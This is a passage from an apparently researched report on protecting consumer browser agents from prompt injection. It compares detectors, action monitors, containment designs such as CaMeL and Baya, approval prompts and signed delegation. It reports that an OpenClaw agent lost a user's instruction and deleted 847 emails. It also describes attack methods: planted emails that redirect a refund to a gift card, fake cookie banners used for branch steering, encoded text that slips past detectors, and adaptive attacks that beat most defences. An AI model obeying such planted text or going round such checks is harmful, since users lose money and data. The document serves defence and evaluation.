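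| Whole sequence | How the steps fit together | The first harmful step, if the pattern only appears later | Longest, because there is more to analyse | It needs a record of the session |
| Device or network | Programs, files and destinations | Clicks inside an encrypted session with a genuine shop | Usually short | Destinations reveal the user's habits |

The agent provider can best check content because it controls what reaches the model. Anthropic, for example, pairs its browser extension with classifiers that scan for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons. An outside security company may get only the page's text, or nothing.

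The reason to follow the whole sequence is that a single action can be innocent or harmful depending on what came before. Křoustek (2026), in *Gen Agent Trust Hub Introduces Agent Detection and Response*, gives the example of deleting a file, which could be routine or could be a hijacked agent hiding what it did. The drawback is having to analyse long records. Uber built a system of this kind for its company agents. According to SourceForge, a first stage flags any session that might be suspicious, and a slower AI investigator examines only those.

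Only some network products detect attacks. In May 2026, Gen launched a VPN for agents, which separates an agent's traffic from the user's and hides its location. That may protect privacy, but an encrypted tunnel would still carry a stolen gift card code.

### BrowseSafe, a detector for web content

Perplexity published its content detector along with the data for testing it. In *BrowseSafe*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) started from 100,000 anonymised samples of what a working browser agent had received. They used these to build 14,719 web pages, about half with a planted attack, and trained the detector on 11,039 of them.

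Nearly all the pages, clean or not, also contained harmless features that resemble attacks, such as hidden form fields and comments in the page's code. In earlier attempts without these decoys, the detectors just memorised the vocabulary of attacks.

The detector works like this:

1. Developers mark every tool that can bring in outside content, such as one that opens a web page or an email.
2. When the agent uses one of these tools, the software takes the raw content. It ignores any AI-written summary, because an attacker could have influenced the summary.
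3. It cuts long pages into pieces and checks them all at once, while the agent's main model plans its next step.
4. If any piece looks malicious, it blocks the whole page.
5. The agent receives a notice in place of the page, so that it can change course and tell the user. The notice leaves out the details of the attack, partly to keep the attacker from using them to improve it.

The fourth step makes it harder to hide an attack in a long page, but it also causes more false alarms. If each piece had an independent 1% chance of setting off a false alarm, a clean page split into ten pieces would have a 9.6% chance of setting off at least one.

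On the test pages, BrowseSafe caught 84.1% of the attacks, and 97.8% of the pages it flagged contained an attack. It typically took less than a second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse as a detector and took 23 to 36 seconds, which is too long to wait on every page.

Across all the detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested, attacks in visible text were harder to catch than attacks in hidden parts of the page, and attacks in languages other than English were the hardest type. BrowseSafe itself did worst when the test attacks were in parts of the page where its training data contained none. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it caught with the share of its flags that were correct, fell from 0.905 to 0.788. It also reads only text, so it can't catch instructions inside an image.

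A month later, the security company Lasso, which sells its own protection for agents, reported that 36% of its attacks got past BrowseSafe (Dror, Oxenberg and Suisa, 2025, *Red Teaming BrowseSafe*). Most of the successful attacks disguised their text with simple encodings. Lasso tested the detector without an agent behind it, so an agent might have ignored or failed to decode some of the attacks that BrowseSafe missed.

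The successor, BrowseSafe++, was published in October 2026 and has 38,675 pairs of pages. The two pages in each pair are identical except that one contains an injection. In 32,187 of the pairs, a working browser agent had encountered the injection on a real site. Chen and colleagues used the pairs to train a much smaller detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, which costs about 18 cents per 1,000 pages to run. The large general-purpose models they compared it with cost between $19 and $181 for the same number of pages.

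The small detector was also more accurate, but its accuracy depended on the format of the page. It wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages when given their HTML code, and 7.4% when given Markdown, a simplified text version that many agents use. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the general-purpose models at this task, wrongly flagged 14% to 15%.

### Norton AI Agent Protection, an action monitor

On 9 April 2026, Gen (2026) released a test version of Norton AI Agent Protection as part of its Norton 360 security suite. The product checks what an agent is about to do, then allows it, blocks it or pauses it for the user to decide. It uses an engine called Sage, which Gen had open-sourced in February.

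The agent's software hands each proposed action to Sage before carrying it out. According to *Architecture*, Gen Digital's technical document for Sage, Sage then extracts any commands, web addresses and file paths from the action. It checks whether the user has permanently approved them and whether it has saved a recent verdict on them. If it finds neither, it compares them with a list of dangerous patterns, looks up the addresses in Gen's database of malicious sites, and examines any software package the agent wants to install.

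Avast, which uses the same engine, gives the example of a package that appeared two hours ago with a name one letter different from that of a popular package. Each check produces a signal with a confidence score, and Sage combines the signals into a verdict. Sage blocks confirmed threats and prompts the user about anything merely suspicious.

Sage's patterns are in plain files that anyone can read, and Norton counts more than 300 patterns. This makes Sage's decisions easier to explain than those of a classifier, which gives only a score. But the product pages and the architecture document give no detection rate or false positive rate.

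If part of Sage fails, the agent's action goes ahead. Gen Digital chose this on the principle that Sage "should never break the agent". Customers would probably uninstall a product that kept stopping their agent for no reason. The drawback is that attackers can bypass a check if they find a way to crash it.

The product supports Claude Code, Cursor and OpenClaw. Only OpenClaw is a consumer assistant, since the other two are mainly coding tools. According to Norton, the product was first available on Windows and reached Macs with version 26.4 of Norton 360. Even for the supported agents, Sage did not yet intercept tool calls through MCP (Gen Digital, 2026).

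A product like this may be unable to monitor an agent that runs in the provider's cloud. Sage has to run on the user's device, inside the agent's own loop, and Křoustek argues that only a program in that position has a complete view. But ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on OpenAI's servers, and Gemini Spark keeps working while the user's laptop is closed. Norton on that laptop can't run inside either agent's loop. It could still block a malicious program that an agent sent to the laptop, but it wouldn't detect the agent changing a refund.

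Even with OpenClaw, Sage would find it hard to stop the shoe return attack. Choosing "gift card" on a genuine shop's refund page involves no dangerous command, file or suspicious address. Stealing the code does involve the attacker's address, but the database lookup only helps if Gen already knows that address is malicious. Sage would have a good chance of stopping an agent that tried to install the password stealer behind the "Yahoo Finance" skill, because that involves a download and a command, but it wouldn't detect a command that users paste into the terminal themselves.

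Gen calls this kind of product "agent detection and response", by analogy with the endpoint detection and response software that companies run on their computers. Křoustek writes that it judges actions "in context, in sequence", but the decision steps in Gen Digital's document examine one action at a time, without comparing it with earlier ones. Křoustek also describes an accident that would be hard to catch with pattern rules. Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, had told an OpenClaw agent to ask before doing anything with her email. During a long session, the agent compressed its memory, lost that instruction and deleted 847 emails. A detector would have needed its own copy of her instruction to stop it.

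The user gives up a little privacy. Norton promises in its April *FAQ* that the user's prompts, files and activity stay on the device. Avast describes the same engine more precisely. It says that commands, file contents and source code stay on the device, but that Sage sends a reputation service the web addresses the agent visits, along with fingerprints of packages and plugins. Those addresses reveal a good deal about what the agent is doing, and some contain private information.

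### Why most alarms are false

A detector that makes few mistakes can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, because malicious pages are so rare. Suppose one page in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 99% of malicious pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among a million pages, it would catch 99 of the 100 malicious ones and wrongly flag 9,999 harmless ones, or about 100 false alarms for each true one.

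In general, if *p* is the share of pages that are malicious, *r* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* its false positive rate, the number of false alarms per true alarm is

*f*(1 − *p*) / (*r* × *p*).

Khodayari and colleagues searched the public web and found planted instructions on about one page in 124,000. At that rate, the same detector raises about 1,250 false alarms for each true one. The table shows the same calculation for real detectors, with rates taken or worked out from their published results.

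| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless pages flagged | False alarms per true alarm at 1 in 10,000 | At 1 in 124,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 99% | 1% | 100 | 1,250 |
| BrowseSafe | 84% | 1.7% | 200 | 2,500 |
| BrowseSafe-Guard on HTML | 98% | 1.35% | 140 | 1,700 |
| BrowseSafe-Guard on Markdown | 94% | 7.4% | 790 | 9,800 |

In BrowseSafe's own test, 97.8% of its flags were correct, but only because half the test pages contained attacks. At the rate of attacks measured on the web, a detector would have to flag fewer than one harmless page in 100,000 for even half of its flags to be correct.

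If an agent reads a hundred pages a day, a detector with a 1% false positive rate will raise about one false alarm a day, while real planted instructions are years apart. If the agent asks the user about every alarm, the user will soon stop reading the questions. If it blocks every flagged page instead, some tasks will fail. In a test with no attacks, BrowseSafe-Guard reduced the share of ordinary tasks that an agent completed from 97.9% to 91.2%.

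Data from real use suggest that most of a detector's flags are false alarms in practice too. To build BrowseSafe++, Chen and colleagues gathered about 1.09 million different pages that a working browser agent had read over the previous year and that its classifier or a set of keyword filters had marked as suspicious. Three large models reviewed the pages and confirmed only 58,036, or 5.3%, as real attempts to redirect an agent. The keyword filters account for many of the rejected pages. But the classifier alone had flagged about 603,000 pages, so even if every confirmed attack was among them, only about one in ten of its flags was right. The review may also have rejected some real attacks, since a page needed four of six votes to be confirmed.

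A second check on the flagged pages can remove most of the false alarms. In the example with a million pages, the first detector flags 99 malicious pages and 9,999 harmless ones. A second detector with the same error rates, run only on those pages, would flag 98 of the malicious pages and about 100 of the harmless ones, or about one false alarm per true alarm. This is why Zhang and colleagues recommend sending borderline pages to a slower, smarter model, and why Uber's system has two stages. The calculation assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic for two language models reading the same text.

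Some correct alarms are also unnecessary, because a good model ignores nearly all the planted instructions on the web. *BASIS* (2026) therefore separates detecting an injection from predicting whether it will work. Its detector predicts whether the model is about to comply by using the model's attention, the internal weights that determine which parts of the input influence each other. That could spare users many interruptions, but only a company that runs the model can access those weights, so an antivirus vendor couldn't add the detector to another company's agent.

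### When the attacker knows about the detector

All these rates come from attacks written without the detector in mind. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, used programs that repeatedly revised an attack based on the defence's response, and ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Adaptive attackers raised the rate above 90% for most of them.

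Four of the twelve defenses were detectors. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them, including Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against the fourth. Many of the successful texts presented the harmful act as an ordinary office procedure. A detector can't flag such text without also raising false alarms on many real office procedures. Adding more detectors didn't solve the problem.

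These attackers could see the detector's confidence score after every attempt, which a criminal might not be able to do. That advantage is easy to get when the detector is public, because anyone can download BrowseSafe or read Sage's rules and practise without setting off an alarm. If a provider keeps its detector on its own servers, attackers have to practise where the provider can watch them. Openness also has benefits, since it allowed Lasso to discover and publish BrowseSafe's difficulty detecting attacks in encoded text.

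Newer detectors have done somewhat better, but not well enough to stop an attacker who keeps trying. Chen and colleagues put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and gave an automated attacker up to 64 tries at each of 1,024 tasks.

| Attacks that succeeded | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| On the first try, with the original text | 4.0% | 1.4% |
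| Within 8 tries | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Within 64 tries | 93.6% | 84.2% |

A more resistant model made a bigger difference than the detector did. Against Claude Sonnet 5 with no detector, attacks succeeded in 30.7% of the tasks within 64 tries. When the attack required the agent to change something, such as by sending a message or submitting a form, the rate was 7.9%, compared with 66.7% for Flash-Lite behind its detector. For someone choosing an agent, the model probably matters more than the detector.

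Strong models also resist fewer attacks when the attacker can keep trying. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), the most robust model tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but 66% when the attacker had its full budget. More capable attacking models also did better, so a defence can become less effective over time even if nobody changes it.

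Other defence research in 2026 has addressed the criticism to varying degrees. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) assumes that the attacker knows everything about the defence except secret credentials. It also counts a defence as failing if it spots the attack but doesn't finish the user's task, which is a stricter standard than most detectors face. *RAISED* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack tool made no progress against most of its test systems, but does not count this as evidence that they are secure, because the tool may simply have failed. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a detector test published in September, still uses only attackers who never adapt.

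### What detection still buys

Nasr and colleagues beat every detector they tried but still consider detectors useful, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. Such attacks are common, and BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.5% of the pages whose planted text was in its original form. It also raised the average number of tries attackers needed per task from 9.7 to 17.0, even if each task they failed counts as only 64 tries. That is little extra work for a criminal with a program that writes the attacks, but it matters more to one who has to try them on real accounts.

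Detectors can also record evidence of an attack. Sage keeps a log on the user's computer, and Gen Digital says each entry includes a session identifier, the agent involved and the signals behind the verdict. If a gift card purchase appears on the user's account, a log like this could show that the agent had just opened an unfamiliar address, which neither the shop's records nor the card statement would show. However, an attacker who gains control of the computer could delete the log.

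The other benefit is that an attack on one user can help protect the next. Once Gen's database lists a malicious address, Sage can block it for everyone, and users can report false alarms so that Gen can correct the rules. Perplexity has used the attacks its detector found as training data for a better one. Chen and colleagues counted 133 combinations of technique, placement and goal that first appeared between January and September 2026, so there is still new material to learn from. However, shared warnings don't protect the first people to meet a new attack, and a criminal whose web address is blocked can register another in minutes.

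## Can limits on the agent contain a successful attack?

Some attacks will get past any detector, so designers also try to limit what a hijacked agent can do. If the agent can't access the mailbox, no planted text can make it forward the mail.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a simple test. Until somebody finds a reliable way to refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

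- It processes untrusted input, such as email from strangers.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An attacker who wants to steal data needs a way to reach the agent, private data the agent can access and a way to send the data out. In Meta's example, an email assistant reads a spam message with instructions to forward the whole inbox. The developer can block this attack by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, by running it without real private data, or by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

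Each option makes the assistant less useful. An assistant that reads only friends' mail would never see a shop's return label. Messages from friends aren't always safe either, since an attacker may have hijacked their agents, as in Zenity's WhatsApp attack.

The shoe return needs all three properties. The agent searches a mailbox that strangers can write to, uses two private accounts and submits a form. Under Meta's rule, an agent doing such a task needs supervision, usually the user's approval, unless it can start a fresh session partway through. Meta acknowledges that users may approve a request blindly, and that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or false information in its answers.

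### CaMeL

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, allows an agent to have all three properties but keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, but no emails or web pages, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
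2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes every tool call itself.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted content, the interpreter passes the content to a "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return a value of the kind the program asked for, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels the value with its source and with who may read it.
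5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, the values and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

Suppose the user wants to tell Bob about a meeting. The program reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's address there, and sends the message to that address. Text planted in the channel can't make the agent delete the user's files, because no line of the program deletes anything. The text could still get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as Bob's. The labels record that the address came from a channel other people can write in, so a policy can refuse to use it. The same policy would refuse Bob's real address if it came from that channel, because the label can't show whether the address is really his.

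CaMeL applies its policies one call at a time, so a task may be nearly finished when a policy stops it. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it starts. One of their rules for payments is, in simplified notation,

AG(*send money* ⇒ ¬(*recipient tainted* ∨ *amount tainted*)).

AG means "at every point on every path through the program", and a value is tainted if it depends on untrusted content. Under this rule, an agent could pay a landlord if the user's request gave the account and the amount of rent, but it couldn't pay an electricity bill if it had to read the amount in an email. The check is also conservative about loops, so it blocks some safe programs.

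### Why web pages are harder

CaMeL suits tools whose effects are known in advance, such as one that sends an email. A browser agent mostly clicks and types, and a click on the same spot can open a product, buy it or delete an account, depending on the page. CaMeL's planning model has no access to the page, so it can't determine in advance what a click will do.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes branches in advance for whatever the screen might show. A quarantined model looks at the screen and answers narrow questions, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and the program uses the answers to pick a branch. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for an agent with well-defined tools.

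The protection greatly reduced the number of tasks the agent could complete. Of 109 desktop tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without it, the protected agent completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% at least once in five attempts. But users would not want an agent to make five attempts at a task such as requesting a refund. The planner's ability mattered most, so newer models would probably do better.

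Foerster and colleagues also found an attack that still works, which they call "branch steering". Most web plans include a branch for closing cookie notices, so an attacker can put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The agent clicks it, as its plan allows, and lands on the attacker's site. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's code and asking a second model, but neither reliably stopped such attacks.

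### Compile-and-execute

In May 2026, Piet and colleagues proposed replacing an agent's clicks with named operations. Each website would have a trusted interface that lists operations, such as searching for products or adding one to the basket, and documents their inputs and effects. Before seeing any live content, the agent would turn the user's request into a program that uses those operations. Piet and colleagues call this "compile-and-execute".

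Protection against injection comes from setting the agent's program before it reads any reviews. If the agent chooses its next step after reading them, even through a trusted interface, a review can still get it to put something in the basket.

Six people examined the 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of imitation websites, to find out how many would suit this approach. They judged that ordinary code could do 81%, and that the other 19% also needed a quarantined model for jobs such as deciding whether a review is negative. No task required a new plan partway through. However, they did not run an agent, and they assumed that every site has a complete interface. WebArena's forum has only 16 official operations, enough for a third of its tasks.

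### Baya

Several of the same researchers then built such an agent, Baya, described in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They first wrote trusted interfaces by hand for four of the WebArena sites. Where a site had no official operation for an action, they wrote a script that clicks through the page.

Baya then handles each task in two phases. In the first, a coding agent with no network access and no credentials writes a Python program and tests it on made-up responses. In the second, a separate process runs the program on the live site with the user's login. If the program fails, the coding agent can revise it up to three times. The agent receives error messages from the trusted interface, such as "Invalid filter field", but no content from the site.

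Chow and colleagues compared Baya with "reactive" agents, which work in the usual way, choosing each step after reading the page. The figures for completed tasks are averages over three models and 581 tasks.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that influenced the agent | Time per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | 327 seconds | $0.70 |
| Reactive, with the same interfaces | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 seconds | $0.34 |
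| Reactive, browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 seconds | $0.16 |

The attack figures come from 84 attack cases on two of the sites, and they count any step towards the attacker's goal. Completed attacks were rare even without Baya. The reactive agents had none in eleven of the twelve combinations of agent, model and site, and a rate of 5.6% in the other. The test is therefore weak evidence of how many thefts Baya would prevent. Baya's design is better evidence, because a program with no line for deleting an account can't delete one. In 98% of runs, no text from the website reached a language model.

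Baya also didn't complete more tasks in every test. In the attack tests on the forum with Claude Sonnet 4.6, it completed 61.1% of the users' tasks, while the reactive agent with the same interfaces completed 91.7% and also resisted every attack.

Some requests don't fit the design. If a user asks an agent to read their email and do whatever their boss wants, the instructions are in the untrusted text, so no program can be written before the agent reads it. Piet and colleagues also think reactive agents are better for exploration, for sites that change often and for tasks that involve many sites. Baya's tests left out all 31 WebArena tasks that involve more than one site, although much of a custodial agent's purpose is to carry information between accounts.

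A compiled program is also brittle. If the user asks for "furnture", the program may search for exactly that word, find nothing and stop, whereas a reactive agent would probably notice the typo. Letting a reactive agent take over then would give the attacker another chance. Piet and colleagues suggest three safer responses. The agent can stop and report the error, write a new program using only the error code and the user's clarification, or, if the user agrees, continue reactively with fewer powers, such as read-only access.

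The largest obstacle for a consumer product is obtaining the interfaces. Shops that object to agents have little reason to provide interfaces for them. An agent provider could have a model explore each site and write the interface, but a comment planted on the site could then corrupt it, which would affect every later task that used it.

Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) avoid most of this work in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*. Their software hides the parts of a page that outsiders write and puts a label such as "user comment" in their place. The agent uses the rest of the page normally. To find out what a hidden part contains, it queries a quarantined model, which can return only yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list. They needed 15 to 30 rules per site to mark the hidden parts on the three real sites they labelled by hand. None of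 their test attacks succeeded, and the cost per task rose by 5% to 84%.

In the one direct comparison, on the code-hosting site, the masked agent completed 75.3% of tasks and Baya completed 92.9%. The masked agent would also struggle with a mailbox, where nearly all the text comes from outsiders. A street address can't be reduced to a number or a yes-or-no answer, so the user would have to approve the text before the agent could see it.

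### The shoe return as a compiled program

Suppose the mail provider and the shop both had trusted interfaces, and the user asked for the refund to be made to their card. The agent could write a program that finds the order number in the mailbox, starts the return at the shop with the refund set to the original card, then finds the shipping label in the mailbox and saves it for the user to print.

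The attacker's fake return notice would still turn up in the search and could completely mislead the quarantined model, but the consequences would be much smaller.

| Harm | Prevented? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The refund becomes a gift card | Yes | The program sets the refund method before it reads any email |
| The agent sends private emails or a gift card code to the attacker | Yes | No step sends email or opens an address found in one |
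| The agent resets the password of another account | Yes | No step asks for a reset |
| The agent returns the wrong order | Partly | A false order number could select a different order, but only one of the user's own |
| The user posts the shoes to the attacker | No | The fake notice can include a false label, and the program was going to fetch a label anyway |
| A thief uses a stolen session cookie | No | The thief doesn't need the agent |

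The false label works because the attacker supplies a bad value for a step the user wanted, much as a seller can steer an agent to the wrong watch. Baya's designers leave such attacks out of scope. The program could avoid this one by getting the label through the shop's interface, if the shop provides labels that way. A CaMeL-style policy could also reject any label that arrives in an email from someone other than the shop.

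### Logged-out browsing and hidden passwords

Some simpler limits work without any preparation by the website. An agent provider can, for example, keep the agent logged out. Meta describes a research assistant whose browser has no saved sessions, so it can read any page and fill in forms, but an attacker who takes it over can't get into anyone's mailbox. A logged-out agent can still compare shoes for a user, but it usually can't return a pair. Browserbase, which sells browsers to companies that build agents, runs each session on its own virtual machine and destroys the machine afterwards, according to its *Your AI browser is one malicious &lt;div&gt; away from going rogue*. That protects the user's computer and later sessions, but not an account that the agent logs in to during the session.

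If the agent has to log in, a credential broker can log in for it. The broker is software that holds the login and uses it without showing it to the model. Google's password manager is one example. Parker (2025) states in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that the model has no direct access to the passwords stored there.

The password can still leak after the broker fills it in. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that some browser agents could read what a user had typed into a password field, even though the page displayed only dots. The agent also must not be able to open the password manager itself, as Comet did with 1Password.

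A broker protects the password but does little to protect the account, because a hijacked agent can do anything the logged-in session allows. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised. Signed spending limits can restrict the agent's payments, but refunds and changes of address need some other limit.

### Google's design for Chrome

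Parker describes several limits on the Gemini agent in Chrome, which work together.

For each task, a gating function decides which sites are relevant. In the full design, some of these sites are read-only for the agent, and on others it can also click and type. The agent receives no content from any other site, including advertisements embedded in a page it is reading. The function never receives untrusted web content, so planted text can't directly cause it to add a site. Google's first version used a single list of sites where the agent could both read and act.

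A separate check lets the model write only known, public web addresses. This makes it harder to send out private information inside an address, as Zenity did with passwords.

Another Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's request and can veto it. The critic receives a description of the action but not the web page. If it keeps rejecting actions, the agent can hand control back to the user.

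Chrome asks the user before its agent opens sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. The agent also tries to pause before consequential actions, such as payments.

Google took part of this design from CaMeL, but Chrome's main model still reads web pages while deciding what to do. Parker therefore calls the model "inherently vulnerable" to injection. The limits around it can block particular actions but can't guarantee that the agent keeps to the user's task.

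In the shoe return, these limits would help most at the last step, when the agent opens an address on the attacker's site with the gift card code in it. The site is unrelated to returning shoes, and the address isn't a known public one. Changing the refund to a gift card is harder to stop, because the agent has permission to act on the shop's site. The critic could veto the change if the description of the action mentioned a gift card, but it probably wouldn't veto a click on "Continue". Parker doesn't specify how much the description includes, or whether a refund counts as a consequential action.

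Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Chrome with Gemini about two months after Parker's post. Chrome still met their conditions for cross-site theft, possibly because Google's first version was simplified. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) describes the same critic and site limits. Neither Google post gives an attack success rate. Google offers researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of these boundaries.

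### Do people read approval prompts?

Meta's rule and Chrome's design both rely on the user to approve or refuse the agent's most dangerous actions. The best figures on how users respond to such requests come from coding agents, which ask for permission far more often than a shopping agent should.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the rate doesn't show how often users catch dangerous ones. In a test with dangerous commands, Anthropic's testers caught only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to the developer site Hyrax. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

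Anthropic used these results to justify making the classifier the default, so it had a reason to want them. But the results agree with older research. *Let the Agent Do It?*, an October 2026 paper, cites studies in which Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and people paid less attention to security warnings the more often they saw them.

Careful users may not have the facts they need either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt displayed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. In the gift card theft, "Submit the return form?" would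 accurately describe the action, but "Send the $90 refund to a gift card instead of your Visa card?" would give the user a reason to say no.

Asking the user questions more often could make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models each question as using up some of a person's attention, and in that model the safest policy is to ask about fewer actions than the agent could. This was a simulation, so providers can't use it to predict how many questions a real shopper will read. It does support saving questions for steps that are hard to undo, such as paying, changing where a refund goes or adding a delivery address.

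People may pay more attention to a plan than to a series of approval prompts. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, though many of those users probably just wanted the work done differently. A compile-and-execute agent could show the user a short summary before it starts, such as "return the black shoes and refund the Visa card". At that point the agent hasn't read any emails or web pages, so an attacker can't have influenced the wording. A reactive agent usually asks for approval after reading the attacker's text, so it may repeat the attacker's explanation of why the gift card is necessary.

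## How can a platform tell an authorised agent from a thief?

A shop or bank can refuse a harmful action even after an attacker has taken over the agent, but first it has to know who is making the request. For example, a request to switch a refund to a gift card could come from the customer directly, from their agent acting on their instructions, from an agent hijacked by a planted email, or from a thief who copied the session cookie, and all four requests can look the same to the shop.

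Fraud systems commonly check a visitor's device, location, typing and mouse movements. An agent in the user's own Chrome has the right device and location, but it may fill in a form faster than any person could. An agent in the provider's cloud connects from a data centre, as many criminal bots do. A shop that loosens its rules to let agents in also lets in more of the thieves' bots, but keeping the rules turns away customers. When Visa launched a scheme for identifying agents in October 2025, Fintech News Singapore reported that merchants' bot detection was blocking valid agents. Nobody seems to have published figures on how much agents have reduced fraud systems' accuracy.

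Investigators have the same difficulty afterwards. South notes that platforms often log an agent's action exactly as if the user had taken it.

### A signed permission for the agent

One proposed answer is authenticated delegation, in which the agent carries a signed permission that any service can check. The service can then confirm that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person allowed the action. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, set out a design that extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "Sign in with Google" buttons. It works like this:

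1. The user signs in with a login provider such as Google. The provider signs an ID token that identifies the user, as it does for ordinary logins.
2. The user registers the agent with the login provider, or the agent's software does so in the background. An agent-ID token identifies this particular agent and can list its abilities and limitations.
3. The user signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens and describes what the agent may do. It also has an expiry time, or an address where services can check whether the user has withdrawn permission.
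4. The agent presents the tokens to the shop. The shop checks the signatures, confirms that the tokens belong together and compares the requested action with the permission.

For the shoe return, the permission could cover one order and allow refunds only to the original card. The shop would then reject the gift card refund even if the planted email had fully taken over the agent. This works only if the shop recognises and enforces such a narrow permission.

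A thief with a copied cookie can skip the identification procedure and pose as the customer. The procedure still helps indirectly, because once honest agents identify themselves, a shop can treat unidentified automation as suspect without turning away as many customers.

The hardest part is specifying what the agent is allowed to do. South and colleagues recommend limiting the agent to particular resources, such as certain folders or websites, because ordinary software can enforce those limits. Open-ended tasks are harder to put into rules. A language model could translate the user's plain-English instructions into formal rules for the user to approve. But the user may miss a mistake, and an attacker could try to inject instructions into the model.

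The design may also require users to sign in separately for each service, and it lets the login provider track the agent from one service to the next. Verifiable credentials, a different standard, let the user reveal only the facts a service needs, without a central provider. But they lack the well-tested support for renewal and revocation that OpenID Connect has.

### Where the login standards fall short

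South's paper for the OpenID Foundation, published nine months later, concludes that existing standards work well when one organisation controls all the services and the user is present. An employee's assistant that searches the company's own databases is an example. A consumer's agent usually uses services run by different companies, and it may keep working for hours after the user has left.

One gap is that many agents impersonate the user. South wants "on-behalf-of" tokens that name both the user and the agent, so that a platform can apply different rules to the agent and log its actions separately. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes standard fields for this, including a record of each delegation when one agent passes work to another.

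Such handovers are one reason revocation can be slow. An agent should give a helper less access than it has itself, and some token formats let it quickly make a weaker copy of its own token without contacting the issuer. But if the user later withdraws permission, no mechanism immediately cancels all the copies. The Shared Signals Framework protocol can notify other services of a revocation in near real time, if they support it. South also suggests tokens that work for a fixed number of actions, which limits the damage when a revocation arrives late.

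For approvals needed after the user has left, South recommends CIBA, a standard that sends the request to the user's phone while the agent waits or does something else. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of these standards, argues that CIBA can't keep up with the number of requests autonomous agents will make. That is a serious problem for a company whose agents make hundreds of changes a minute, but less so for someone who buys a few things a week.

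For consumers, the most important gap is in the browser. An agent that clicks through a website in the user's session never requests a token, so the platform cannot check what the user has permitted the agent to do. Newer schemes for web requests and payments are designed to fill parts of this gap.

### Four schemes in late 2026

| Scheme | What carries a signature | Who checks it | What it proves | Adoption |
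|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Each web request | The website, or a company that filters its traffic | Which provider's agent sent the request | Several agent providers and large network companies |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | A web request, with the agent's purpose | The merchant | Visa has approved this agent | Twelve launch partners, no usage figures |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | The user's instructions and the resulting purchase | Merchants and card issuers | The cardholder authorised the agent on these terms | Open specification, no usage figures |
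| Google's AP2 | The basket and the payment, or limits on them | The merchant, the user's wallet and the payment processor | The user, or an agent the user authorised, approved this purchase | No complete public deployment as of August 2026 |

ChatGPT's cloud browser signs its requests using a scheme called **Web Bot Auth**. *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots*, a June 2026 draft from the IETF, the body that writes many internet standards, requires the agent to sign at least the site's name or the full web address. The signature also includes when it was created, when it expires and which key made it. Neither the name nor the address includes what the agent types into a form, so a signature that covers only those can't reveal whether someone changed the form's contents on the way to the site.

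*Web Bot Auth*, a guide by the vendor Fingerprint, reports that OpenAI, Browserbase and Manus sign their requests and that Cloudflare, AWS and Akamai support the signing scheme. The scheme was still a draft in September, when Meunier and Major (2026) published a new version, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*.

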